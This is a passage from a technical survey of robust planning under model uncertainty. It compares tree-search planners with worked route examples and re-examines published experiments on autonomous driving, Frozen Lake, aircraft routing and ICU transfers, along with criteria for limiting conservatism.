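where $V_i^\pi$ is the policy's expected return under model $i$ and $\mathcal B$ is the set of weights that the adversary may choose. One option is conditional value at risk, which averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the belief. The adversary can then raise each weight to at most $b_i/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the planner is an ordinary Bayesian one. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, only the worst model on the list matters.

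Suppose the robot from the route example assigns 70% probability to a crash rate of 0.04 and 30% to 0.12. The fast route is worth 7.6 under the first model and 2.8 under the second, and the slow route is worth 6 under both. A Bayesian robot values the fast route at 6.16 and takes it. With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary doubles the weight of the second model to 60%, which lowers the fast route's value to 4.72, so the robot takes the slow route. The switch occurs at $\alpha=0.9$.

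RAMCP solves this game by *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average behaviour so far:

1. The planner estimates the return of its average policy under each model.
2. The adversary finds the permitted weights that are worst for that policy, which is a small linear program.
3. The planner improves its search tree against the adversary's average weights, and adds the resulting policy to its own average.

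Sharma and colleagues give two versions of RAMCP. RAMCP-F converges to an optimal policy for the chosen risk measure and keeps a single tree throughout. RAMCP-I runs faster and gave similar results in their tests, but has no such guarantee.

RAMCP's policies depend on the whole history, so the agent can learn during a run which model is true, and the plan accounts for the value of that information. In the earlier example with actions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, where the first step after $a$ reveals the model, RAMCP would correctly value $a$ at 1. CAR-MCTS and the other rectangular planners cannot learn this, because their adversary may choose a different model at each state or node. Sharma and colleagues also argue that worst-case planning over a set is usually too conservative, since it ignores how plausible each model is. Shazman and colleagues object that RAMCP works only if the uncertainty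 has a specific parametric form. Its linear program also requires a finite list of models, so a friction coefficient between 0.25 and 0.35 would have to be represented by a few values.

### If the true model is outside the set

None of these guarantees says anything directly about the true system if its model is not in the set. CAR-MCTS can prove that an action is the best one against every allowed model, and the action may still be a bad one. For small misses, the lower bound degrades gradually. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in every state and for every action the true probabilities are within a total variation distance $e$ of some allowed distribution. The error costs at most $e$ times the number of remaining steps at each transition, so over $H$ steps the true return of a policy is at most

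$$e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

below its robust value. With five steps and $e=0.02$, that is 0.2. With 20 steps it is 3.8.

Outcomes that the simulator cannot produce are a different problem. In their experiments, Massas and Indelman give zero probability to every successor that the nominal model rules out, so their bounds do not cover a hole missing from the map. RSS offers some protection because its fail state is at least as bad as anything the map might have left out, but the true probability of such an outcome must be small enough for the true model to stay within the radius. RAMCP has no comparable safeguard, because its adversary can put more weight on an unlikely model only if that model is already on the list.

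## Tests in which the planner's model is wrong

The simulations below test how much a robust plan helps when the planner's model is wrong. The researchers know the true model, let the planner use a different one, and measure how well the plan does on the true system. The planner's model may make the system look safer than it is, which is the error that worst-case planning guards against. If the model instead makes the system look more dangerous than it is, a robust planner adds caution to a plan that is already too cautious.

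### Cars with unknown routes

In their 2019 tests, Leurent and colleagues placed a car at the entrance to a simulated roundabout with flowing traffic. The car can keep going, change lanes to either side, speed up or slow down, and it earns more by driving fast along its route without colliding. The other cars follow standard equations for keeping their distance and changing lanes. In the first test, the planner knows how the other drivers behave but not which way each will go at the next junction, so its uncertainty set is a finite list. In the second, it knows the routes but not the parameters of the drivers' behaviour, and it relies on interval bounds. The results cover 100 episodes:

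| Unknown | Planner | Lowest return | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Ordinary | 2.09 | 8.85 | 3.53 |
| Routes | Robust | 8.99 | 10.78 | 0.34 |
| Behaviour | Ordinary | 1.99 | 9.95 | 2.38 |
| Behaviour | Robust | 7.88 | 10.73 | 0.61 |
| Nothing | Planner with the true model | 9.83 | 10.84 | 0.16 |

When routes were unknown, the robust planner's mean return was 0.06 below that of the planner with the true model, while the ordinary planner's was 1.99 below. Most of the ordinary planner's shortfall probably came from a minority of very bad episodes. If 22% of its episodes had a return of 2.1 and the rest had 10.8, the mean would be 8.9 and the standard deviation 3.6, close to the actual figures. The same calculation for unknown behaviour gives about 10% bad episodes. The robust planner therefore seems to have prevented occasional very bad episodes, most likely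 collisions, and changed little in a typical drive.

Its worst episode was 1.95 below the true-model planner's worst when behaviour was unknown and 0.84 below when routes were unknown. Loose interval bounds may explain the larger gap with unknown behaviour.

The baseline in these tests is weak because the ordinary planner uses a model drawn uniformly at random from the uncertainty set instead of a best estimate. If three other cars could each take one of three exits, a random draw would get all three right only once in 27 tries. A planner that predicted the exits from the cars' lanes and speeds would be right more often, so the table probably overstates the advantage of robust planning over a competent ordinary planner. The tests also favor the robust planner because the true model is always in its uncertainty set and the simulated drivers follow the same equations it uses.

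### Planning with an estimate instead of a guess

A year later, Leurent and colleagues gave the ordinary planner an estimate of the unknown parameters. Their first task is to push an object across a plane to a goal without hitting obstacles. The friction coefficients in the two directions are different and unknown. Both planners know the form of the equations of motion, estimate the coefficients as they go, and search over the same four pushes. The ordinary planner treats the estimate as exact, while the robust planner plans for the whole confidence region. The reward at each step is zero in a collision and otherwise increases as the object gets closer to the goal.

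The second task is to cross an intersection where the other vehicles' routes and behaviour parameters are both unknown. Here there are two ordinary planners. One is told every vehicle's true route. The other has to pick the route model that has predicted the vehicle's movements best so far. The robust planner keeps every possible route in its set. Each row of the table summarises 100 runs:

| Task | Planner | Runs with a collision | Lowest return | Mean return |
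|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Ordinary | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Obstacles | Robust | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Obstacles | True model | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Obstacles | Learned policy | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Intersection | Ordinary, told the routes | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Intersection | Ordinary, best-fitting routes | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Intersection | Robust | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Intersection | True model | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
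| Intersection | Learned policy | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The obstacle task is the cleanest comparison of these tests because the two planners differ only in how they treat the uncertainty. Robust planning lowered mean return by 0.8, or about 6%, a difference of about three standard errors. The ordinary planner's mean already includes its four collisions, so that planner would be the better choice if the reward function covered everything that matters. The argument for the robust planner is that a collision does more harm than the reward function reflects.

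The evidence that the robust planner collides less often is weaker than it looks in the table. If two planners were equally safe and had four collisions between them in 200 runs, the ordinary planner would have all four about 6% of the time. A planner with no collisions in 100 runs may still have a true collision rate of up to 3%. The lowest returns, 2.8 and 10.4, are far apart, but each comes from a single run.

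Leurent and colleagues also tracked how much return each planner lost relative to optimal play as measurements accumulated. The robust planner's average loss shrank steadily, even though this task violates the conditions of their theorem. The ordinary planner's average loss was smaller, but its largest losses were greater.

Leurent and colleagues conclude from the intersection tests that the robust planner gives up some average performance, but this is true only in comparison with the planner that is told the routes, which the robust planner doesn't know. The robust planner did better on all three measures than the ordinary planner that has to infer the routes. It had no collisions and the ordinary planner had 33, a difference that is not due to chance. The robust planner probably did better because a wrong route is a large and abrupt error. A slightly wrong friction coefficient shifts the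 predicted path a little, but a car that goes straight on when it was expected to turn off ends up directly in the way.

The size of the loss against the better-informed planner is uncertain, because two of the printed standard deviations look swapped. The table gives 1.5 for the planner that is told the routes and 0.3 for the one that infers them. But a single run at 3.5, when the mean is 6.4, is enough to produce a standard deviation of 0.29 in 100 runs, so a figure of 0.3 would allow almost no variation in the other 99, including the other collisions. If the two figures are exchanged, the results are consistent, and the loss of 0.2 is more than four standard errors instead of little more than one.

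The learned policies come from DQN, a reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without a model. DQN trained for 3,000 episodes on each task and collided in about 900 of them on the obstacle task and 1,060 at the intersection. The trained policies still collided more often than the robust planner, which started with the equations and had only one episode to learn the coefficients.

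### A bet with the wrong odds

Dam and colleagues tested Robust-Power-UCT against the same kind of tree search with ordinary backups. They used 100 random seeds, a discount factor of 0.99, and a radius of 0.5 except in one test of set sizes.

In the first problem, a gambler starts with 5 units and must reach 10. The gambler can bet up to all of their capital and wins each bet with a fixed probability $p$. The planners assumed $p$ was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, then played games in which it had other values. The success rates appear only in charts, but Dam and colleagues report that the robust planners were more consistent when the assumed odds were wrong. They explain that an ordinary planner assuming $p\ge0.5$ stakes everything on one bet and fails badly if the true $p$ is lower, while the robust planners preserve capital by making a series of smaller bets.

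This explanation does not fit the game. A single bet of 5 wins with probability $p$. Betting one unit at a time reaches 10 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^5}.$$

| True $p$ | One bet of 5 | Bets of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |

Small bets are better when the odds are favourable, because the advantage adds up over many bets. When the odds are unfavourable, the disadvantage adds up, so the gambler should bet as few times as possible. Discounting lowers the value of small bets to about 0.74 if a win pays 1, but an ordinary planner that assumes $p=0.6$ should still choose them. A robust planner should consider a much lower $p$ and make the large bet.

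The success rates could still be right. An exact robust planner would do better than an ordinary one if the true $p$ were 0.4, and worse if it were 0.6. But the behaviour Dam and colleagues describe would produce the opposite pattern, so either their description is mistaken or the searches were far from optimal.

A radius of 0.5 is also very large for this game. If nature can move that much probability from winning to losing, an assumed $p$ of 0.4 can fall to zero. No betting strategy then has any chance of success in the worst case, so all bets have the same worst-case value for an exact robust planner.

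The second problem is when to exercise an American option, which gives its owner the right to trade at a fixed price at any time before it expires. The uncertain quantity is the probability that the market price rises at each step. When the ordinary planner assumed a probability of 0.5, its average reward was about 5 if that was correct and nearly zero if the true probability was 0.8. The robust planners' average reward varied little across the probabilities tested, from 0.4 to 0.8.

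Such a flat line is easy to achieve, because an owner who exercises the option at once receives the same amount whatever the market does next. Dam and colleagues describe the robust planners' returns as conservative but stable, so the planners may have done something close to this. Whether that is a good result depends on how much reward they gave up when the model was right.

### When the true model gives the worse plan

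The most detailed results of Dam and colleagues come from Frozen Lake on a 4-by-4 grid, with 4,000 simulations for planning. The slip probability is the chance that a random move replaces the one the agent chose. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal for some of the 30 combinations they tested:

| Slip in the model | True slip | Ordinary | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
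|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 71 | 71 | 62 | 72 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 34 | 39 | 33 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

When the slip was 0.3 in the model but 0.5 in reality, the ordinary planner succeeded in 7% of runs. The total variation set raised this only to 8%, but the chi-squared set raised it to 18% and the Wasserstein set to 20%. A worst-case plan should withstand this kind of error, where the ice is more slippery than in the model.

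Yet the chi-squared and Wasserstein planners have the same advantage when the model is correct. With a slip of 0.3 both in the model and on the lake, the chi-squared planner succeeded in 35% of runs, the Wasserstein planner in 32% and the ordinary planner in 10%. The robust planners' success also did not hold up better as the lake became more slippery. Between true slips of 0.3 and 0.5, the ordinary planner lost about a third of its successes and the chi-squared planner about half. The robust planners started with a higher success rate, which must have come from something other than protection against model error. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty leads to more reliable decisions even when the model is correct.

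The first row points to a different cause, the ordinary planner's search. On a lake with a slip of 0.3, this planner reached the goal in 71% of runs when its model had no slipping, but in only 10% when its model was correct. With the true probabilities and enough search, it would find a policy about as good as any other, including the one that succeeded in 71% of runs. Its search must therefore have failed once its simulations included slips. A simulated agent that slips often rarely gets to the goal, so the planner may see too few successes to tell good actions from bad ones.

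The robust planners also did best or nearly best with a model without slipping, at every true slip. In that row, where the search works and the model is too optimistic, the four planners are hard to tell apart. A chi-squared set around a deterministic model contains only that model, so the chi-squared planner is then essentially an ordinary planner, and the 9-point gap between them at a true slip of 0.3 indicates how much results can differ by chance alone. The largest gain in the row is the Wasserstein planner's at a true slip of 0.5, 45% against 34%, but with 100 runs each, this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

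The shape of the set may explain why total variation helped so little. A total variation set lets nature move probability to any state, including a hole on the far side of the lake. The worst case is then about as bad in the middle of the ice as at the edge of a hole, so the planner gains little by keeping away from holes. A chi-squared set lets nature reweight only the outcomes that the simulator has produced, and a Wasserstein set lets it move less probability the farther it moves it. Both therefore lower the value of cells next to holes in particular. That would make differences between actions larger and easier to find in a noisy search, whether or not the model is right.

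All four planners reached the goal in 100% of runs when the model assumed no slipping and the true slip probability was 0.1. This result is implausible if the grid was the standard 4-by-4 map, where every route exposes the agent to a neighbouring hole at least four times, with at least a 2.5% chance of slipping in each time. No policy could succeed more than about 90% of the time on that map, so 100 successes in a row would be extremely unlikely. Either the map or the slipping differed from the description, or these entries belong to another setting.

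### A model that exaggerates the danger

Massas and Indelman mostly tested errors in the other direction, where the planner's model overestimates the chance of slipping. Their lake is a 16-by-16 grid with a true slip probability of 0.05, while the planners' models assume values between 0.01 and 0.6. A slip can move the agent up to eight cells in any direction, so from the middle of the grid one action can lead to almost any of the 256 cells. They compared CAR-MCTS with ordinary UCT, Robust-Power-UCT and Robust Sparse Sampling (RSS), with 20 runs per setting.

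With a lookahead of 11 steps, CAR-MCTS earned nearly the maximum return for every assumed slip up to 0.5 and did worse at 0.6. The returns of UCT and Robust-Power-UCT fell sharply as the assumed slip rose. The comparison omits RSS because its search takes too long at that depth.

At an assumed slip of 0.5, the nominal model overstates the chance of slipping tenfold. The worst model in the uncertainty set is even more dangerous, so a planner that prepares for it uses a model even further from the true one. Caution is therefore unlikely to explain the success of CAR-MCTS. A more plausible explanation is that CAR-MCTS weights each sampled outcome by its exact nominal probability, whereas the other three planners use its frequency in their samples. Those frequencies are very noisy when slips scatter over so many cells and the budget is between 20 and 200 simulations. A lucky slip that lands near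 the goal can make a bad action look good in a sample average, but CAR-MCTS weights that slip by its tiny nominal probability.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. Massas and Indelman compared slips of up to eight cells with slips of one cell, using a lookahead of three steps and 500 seeds per setting. Several of the competing planners did much better with the shorter slips, although their models were just as wrong about how often the agent slips. The performance of CAR-MCTS hardly changed. The larger number of outcomes, which makes the search harder, thus seems to explain much of the competitors' loss on the original lake. Running CAR-MCTS with a radius of zero would settle this, because it would keep the same search but remove the allowance for model error.

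The choice of radius also helped the robust planners somewhat. In each setting, Massas and Indelman adjusted the radius so that the uncertainty set contained the true model, and in the 500-seed test they used the smallest radius that did so. Nobody could do this outside a simulation, because it requires knowing how wrong the planner's model is.

The radius may also explain the drop at an assumed slip of 0.6. There, the agent's chosen move has a probability of about 0.4 and the radius is 0.54. Nature can cancel the move altogether, so the set includes models in which all four actions have the same effect. At an assumed slip of 0.5, the chosen move has a probability of about 0.5 and the radius is about 0.44, so the agent's choice always has some influence. Massas and Indelman attribute the drop more generally to the growing size of the set.

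The 500-seed test also covers optimistic errors, because the true slip ranges from 0.01 to 0.3. When the true slip is 0.3 and the model assumes 0.01, the planner badly underestimates the danger. CAR-MCTS had the highest or nearly the highest success rate across the tested conditions. This is better evidence than the main comparison that it protects against model errors, although the cause of its success is still in doubt.

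RSS did poorly. With two sampled successors per action it was often no better than ordinary UCT and sometimes worse, and with three or four it improved only inconsistently. Yet it drew about 10 to 70 times as many samples per decision as the other planners. Indelman also co-wrote the RSS paper, so the test was not run solely by competitors. But Shazman and colleagues used 50 successors per action at the same depth in their own experiments, and a full tree of that size needs about 8 million samples per decision. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well RSS withstands a wrong model when it has the samples it was designed for.

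In a smaller experiment on a 4-by-4 grid, Massas and Indelman computed the best action under the true model and counted how often each planner chose it, which removes the luck of individual runs. CAR-MCTS chose it more often than its competitors over almost the whole range of errors. This is useful, but a robust planner is meant to choose the action with the best worst case, which often differs from the best action under the true model. A high score here therefore again suggests an accurate search.

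### Where the two Frozen Lake studies disagree

Robust-Power-UCT clearly beats ordinary search in the study by Dam and colleagues, but its performance falls about as sharply as that of ordinary search in the study by Massas and Indelman. Massas and Indelman model the uncertainty with total variation sets, the one version that barely helped in the original study, with 12% against 10% when the model was right and 8% against 7% when it was too optimistic. The two studies therefore agree on that version. Chi-squared and Wasserstein sets have not been tested a second time on the larger lake.

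The remaining differences make any closer comparison difficult:

| | Dam and colleagues | Massas and Indelman, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 by 4 | 16 by 16 |
| Reach of a slip | 1 cell | up to 8 cells |
| Simulations | 4,000 | 20 to 200 |
| Radius | 0.5 throughout | 0.04 to 0.54, set to contain the true model |
| Slip in the model | 0 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| True slip | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.05 |

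Both studies found, without setting out to, that ordinary search gets worse as its model becomes more slippery, even when the lake itself stays the same. Dam and colleagues' table shows this at every true slip level, even where a more slippery model is closer to the truth. A planner that fails more because its model contains more randomness has a search problem. A robust backup may or may not reduce that problem, and either result is little evidence of how robust the plan is to model error.

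### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

In most of these tests, the set contains the true model. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, looked at what happens when it does not. They use Bayesian planners that do not prepare for the worst case, and they argue that a guarantee against the worst case is impossible in traffic because another driver who wanted to cause a collision could easily do so.

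The task is to cross a four-lane motorway, from the rightmost lane to the leftmost, within 1,000 metres. Every other driver has eight fixed parameters, such as desired speed, preferred time gap and politeness. The planner cannot see these parameters but can infer them from how each car moves. Vehicles never collide in the simulation, because they always brake in time. A run counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drives slower than 15 m/s.

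One simple planner assumes that every driver is average. It often reaches the left lane but causes many unsafe situations. Another treats each driver's character as if it were redrawn at every time step, so its plans don't account for learning about drivers. It can drive very safely, but it reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. POMCPOW, a tree search that tracks many possible characters for each driver and plans with all of them, typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half compared with these two planners.

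To test a planner that assumes the wrong range of driver characters, Sunberg and Kochenderfer kept its assumptions fixed and scaled the true range around the average driver by a factor between 0.2 and 2. The planner assumes that drivers prefer a gap of 1 to 2 seconds. With a factor of 2, the true gaps run from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. With a factor of 0.2, they run from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, so the planner's range is much too wide.

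When the true range was narrower than the planner's, the planner performed almost as well as one given every driver's character. Its performance fell, both in absolute terms and relative to that better-informed planner, when the true range was wider. Traffic with more uniform drivers is also easier to handle, but the comparison between the two planners allows for that. Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend choosing a range on the wide side.

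A simple explanation is that the planner learns by ruling out the characters in its range that do not fit its observations. A range that is too wide therefore does little harm after a while, but if the range is too narrow, the planner can never learn a character outside it. With a factor of 2, half of the drivers prefer a time gap that the planner's range excludes.

Errors about the correlations between parameters mattered less. Some planners assumed that all of a driver's parameters were correlated, so that a driver who prefers high speeds also keeps short gaps, while others assumed the parameters were independent. Performance did not drop abruptly when the assumption was wrong, though planners that assumed correlation did better when the parameters were correlated.

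Sunberg and Kochenderfer also made planners more cautious, without improving their models, by raising the penalty for unsafe events. In two cases, including the planner that assumes average drivers, this did not bring the expected gain in safety. They think that this planner chose slower, more careful routes and so spent longer on the road, where its inaccurate model had more opportunities to make wrong predictions. Consistent with this, the rate of hard braking per kilometre fell as the penalty rose.

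A wide range of possible parameters can make a worst-case planner perform worse. A Bayesian planner gives little weight to extreme drivers, and even less after observing the traffic, but a max-min planner acts on the extremes for as long as they remain in the set. Dam and colleagues found this effect in the gambling problem, where they assumed a 0.6 chance of winning and tried five sizes of Wasserstein set. Policies planned with the smallest sets did better when the true chance was 0.6 or higher, and those planned with the largest did better when it was lower.

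## What conservatism costs and how its degree is chosen

A larger uncertainty set protects against larger errors but can reduce the return more when the nominal model is right. In the route example, the fast route is worth $10-60p$ per trip at a crash probability of $p$, and the slow route is always worth 6. Choosing the slow route therefore loses 1.6 per trip if $p$ is 0.04, as the nominal model assumes, but gains 3.2 if $p$ is 0.12.

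### The price of a larger radius

Let the radius $\rho$ be the largest amount by which the crash probability may exceed 0.04. The robust value of the fast route is then $7.6-60\rho$, and the robot switches to the slow route once $\rho$ exceeds 0.027. The last two columns compare the robust plan with the ordinary one, which takes the fast route.

| Radius | Robust value of fast route | Robust choice | Gain if $p=0.04$ | Gain if $p=0.12$ |
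|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | fast | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | fast | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 5.8 | slow | −1.6 | +3.2 |
| 0.08 | 2.8 | slow | −1.6 | +3.2 |

The robot's performance under the nominal model is unchanged up to a radius of 0.027, then drops all at once and falls no further at larger radii. In a problem with many states, the plan changes in one state after another as the radius grows, so performance usually falls in smaller steps. A planner can work out this loss beforehand by computing the robust policy for several radii and evaluating each one under the nominal model.

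The usual way of choosing a radius ignores this loss. With 2 crashes in 50 trips, the exact upper bound on $p$ passes 1/15 at a confidence level of about 66%, so a planner takes the fast route at 60% confidence and the slow route at 95%. The 95% level is a statistical convention unrelated to the 1.6 and 3.2 at stake.

What does matter is how likely the higher crash rate is. Suppose $p$ is 0.12 with probability $q$ and 0.04 otherwise. Choosing the slow route then gains on average

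$$3.2q-1.6(1-q)=4.8q-1.6,$$

which is positive if $q$ is above 1/3. Someone who considers the higher rate a remote possibility should therefore take the fast route, unless a crash does more harm than the reward reflects.

### Routing aircraft around storms

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, plan the path of one aircraft through airspace where forecasts predict storms. Controllers and airlines chose routes three to four hours ahead, using forecasts with a false alarm rate of 0.75 and a probability of detection of 0.28. Common practice was to treat every forecast storm zone as closed, so aircraft often detoured around clear air and crowded the remaining routes.

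In the model, each zone is either stormy or clear, and its state may change at random every 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes before reaching a zone, the pilot knows for certain whether it is stormy. The plan specifies where to fly next for each combination of storms, so the aircraft can head for a zone that may be stormy and turn away if it is. Nilim and colleagues count past weather changes, build a 95% confidence region from the counts, and minimise the worst-case expected distance.

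Suppose the direct flight takes 100 minutes, an early detour takes 110, and a late detour takes 130. If the zone is stormy with probability $q$, heading for it takes $100+30q$ minutes on average. At $q=0.25$ that is 107.5 minutes, so an ordinary planner heads for the zone. If a robust planner allows for $q$ up to 0.4, the worst-case average is 112 minutes, so it takes the early detour. The detour is 2.5 minutes longer than heading for the zone if $q$ is 0.25, and 2 minutes shorter if $q$ is 0.4. With an upper limit of 0.3, the robust planner also heads for the zone. A robust plan can therefore be less cautious than closing every forecast zone.

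The main published result is the much better worst-case travel time in Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 article. It shows only the benefit of this trade-off, and an improvement is expected because robust planning optimises the worst case. To judge the trade-off, an airline would also need to know how much delay robust planning adds when the storm estimates are right.

Nilim and colleagues also assume, for their demonstration, that zones without a forecast storm stay clear. But with a detection probability of 0.28, the forecast misses about 72% of storms. No model in the uncertainty set includes these missed storms, so increasing the set's radius does not protect against them.

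### Moving patients to intensive care early

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies when a hospital should move a ward patient to the intensive care unit (ICU) before an emergency forces it to. The data cover 174,632 hospital stays at 21 hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider. Each ward patient has one of ten severity scores. Every six hours, a patient who stays on the ward moves to another score, recovers, dies, or suffers a crisis that requires intensive care. Because there are so many records, the estimated probabilities of these outcomes have margins of error of only about 0.0001 to 0.001.

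Under the study's assumptions, the best policy transfers every patient at or above some severity score, and the robust threshold is never higher than the ordinary one. In the main example, the ordinary policy transfers patients who score 6 or more (10.2% of patients), while the robust policy transfers those who score 5 or more (27.1%). Allowing for very small errors in the probabilities can therefore lead to almost three times as many early transfers.

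The robust policy transfers more patients to the ICU because the model treats the results of a transfer as known, so the worst case lowers only the value of waiting on the ward. But the benefit of an early transfer is also an estimate. If the uncertainty set included errors in that estimate, the robust policy might transfer fewer patients.

Grand-Clément and colleagues then simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of ICU beds. They compared random errors within the 95% intervals with worst-case errors from three uncertainty sets:

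| Errors in the ward probabilities | Relative change in mortality | Relative change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random draws | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average |
| Worst case, smallest set | 18% to 23% higher | up to 2.5% higher |
| Worst case, two other sets | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5% higher |

Overall mortality in the data was 3.2%, so a relative rise of 18% to 23% would add about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Mortality rose by similar proportions under every threshold, so the robust policy does not avoid this loss. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the hospital model is sensitive to errors than that robust planning protects patients from them.

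The true figure probably lies between the random and worst-case figures. Random errors in 130 probabilities largely cancel out, whereas in the worst case every error is harmful. Sampling errors alone would almost never produce that case, but a change in the patient population could push many probabilities in the same direction. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider their rectangular set the least plausible of the three because its worst case lowers every recovery probability and raises every death probability at the same time.

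They also describe a manager who wants the lowest mortality with an average ICU occupancy of at most 72%. Under the nominal model, the manager would transfer patients with a score of 5 or higher, but the worst case in the smallest uncertainty set would raise occupancy to 74.0%. Starting at 6 keeps worst-case occupancy at 71.9%. Guarding against a full ICU therefore lowers the share of patients transferred from 27.1% to 10.2%, whereas guarding against poor outcomes on the ward, as in the earlier result, raises it.

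### Choosing a milder criterion

A planner can also limit caution by changing the criterion instead of shrinking the set.

**The percentile criterion**, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, ignores a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad cases. It starts from a probability distribution over models, given the data, and solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\bigl(v^{\pi,P}\ge y\bigr)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

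If every crash probability was equally plausible before the 50 trips, there is now a 33% chance that the true probability exceeds 1/15. The robot therefore takes the fast route only if $\varepsilon$ is above 33%. The fast route scores 2.9 at $\varepsilon=5\%$ and 6.4 at $\varepsilon=40\%$.

In longer problems, the percentile criterion is less cautious than combining separate worst cases, because many unrelated estimates are unlikely to be near their worst values at once. It has no simple Bellman equation, because the 5% point of a sum is generally not the sum of the 5% points. It also does not measure how bad the excluded cases are, so at $\varepsilon=5\%$ a policy that loses 5,000 in the worst 4% of models can score as well as one that loses 50.

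**A weighted mix** gives weight $w$ to the worst case and the rest to the nominal model:

$$\max_\pi\Bigl\{(1-w)\,v^{\pi,\hat P}+w\min_{P\in\mathcal P}v^{\pi,P}\Bigr\},$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model. With crash probabilities up to 0.12, the fast route scores $7.6-4.8w$, so the robot switches at $w=1/3$. For a single decision, this is the same as multiplying the radius by $w$, but over many steps it is not. In the earlier 20-step task, the chance of finishing is 0.67 under the nominal model and 0.36 in the worst case, and an equal mix gives 0.51. Halving the radius gives $0.965^{20}$, or 0.49.

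The mix is a special case of a *distributionally robust* MDP, in which nature chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over models instead of a single model. Ou and Bi give the general form as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\bigl[v^{\pi,P}\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of allowed distributions. If every allowed distribution must give the nominal model a weight of at least $1-w$, and may place the rest anywhere in $\mathcal P$, the result is the weighted mix. Ou and Bi credit the framework to Xu and Mannor (2012) and note that under some assumptions it reduces to standard robust planning, so it can be solved just as efficiently.

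**Minimax regret** compares each policy with the best one for the same model:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Bigl(\max_{\pi'}v^{\pi',P}-v^{\pi,P}\Bigr).$$

Minimax regret counts missed opportunities as well as losses. Suppose the crash probability lies between 0.007 and 0.12, the exact 95% lower and upper bounds. The largest regret is 3.2 for the fast route, at $p=0.12$, and 3.6 for the slow route, at $p=0.007$. Minimax regret therefore chooses the fast route, while the worst-case criterion would choose the slow one for the same range of probabilities.

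Regret builds up along a run, because each action adds the amount by which it falls short of the best action. For a fixed model and a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the regret $g$ satisfies

$$g(s)=v^*(s)-q^*(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s'),$$

where $v^*$ and $q^*$ are the optimal values of states and actions under that model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use a Bellman equation for regret in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Their dynamic programming algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent. When they are linked, the planner chooses among short sub-policies that run for several steps, trading more computation for a better solution. The algorithm significantly outperformed existing methods on both synthetic and real-world problems.

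A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even when the new option is not chosen. Suppose $p$ is either 0.04 or 0.12. The largest regret is then 1.6 for the slow route and 3.2 for the fast one, so the robot takes the slow route. Now add a motorway that is worth 9.5 if $p$ is 0.04 and 0 if $p$ is 0.12. The slow route's largest regret rises to 3.5, the fast route's stays at 3.2, and the motorway's is 6, so the robot switches to the fast route.

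**Robust satisficing** starts from a target return $\tau$ and looks for the policy that still meets it under the largest errors:

$$\max_\pi\ \max\Bigl\{\rho:\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_\rho}v^{\pi,P}\ge\tau\Bigr\},$$

where $\mathcal P_\rho$ is the uncertainty set with radius $\rho$. For a target of 5, the fast route tolerates an error of $(7.6-5)/60=0.043$, while the slow route tolerates any error, so the robot goes slow. For a target of 6.5, the slow route always falls short, and the robot takes the fast route with a margin of 0.018. The planner can find the best margin by solving ordinary robust problems and repeatedly halving the range of possible radii.

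The table applies each criterion to the record of 2 crashes in 50 trips. Higher scores are better for every criterion except regret, for which lower is better.

| Criterion | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $p$ up to 0.12 | 2.8 | 6 | slow |
| Percentile, $\varepsilon=5\%$ | 2.9 | 6 | slow |
| Percentile, $\varepsilon=40\%$ | 6.4 | 6 | fast |
| Weighted mix, $w=0.5$ | 5.2 | 6 | slow |
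| Weighted mix, $w=0.25$ | 6.4 | 6 | fast |
| Largest regret, $p$ from 0.007 to 0.12 | 3.2 | 3.6 | fast |
| Margin for a target of 5 | 0.043 | unlimited | slow |
| Margin for a target of 6.5 | 0.018 | misses target | fast |

Every criterion still requires someone to choose a number. A delivery firm's contract may provide a natural target, and a regulator may have set an acceptable risk. Without such a starting point, a weight of 0.5 seems no easier to defend than a radius of 0.03.

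### How much data robustness needs

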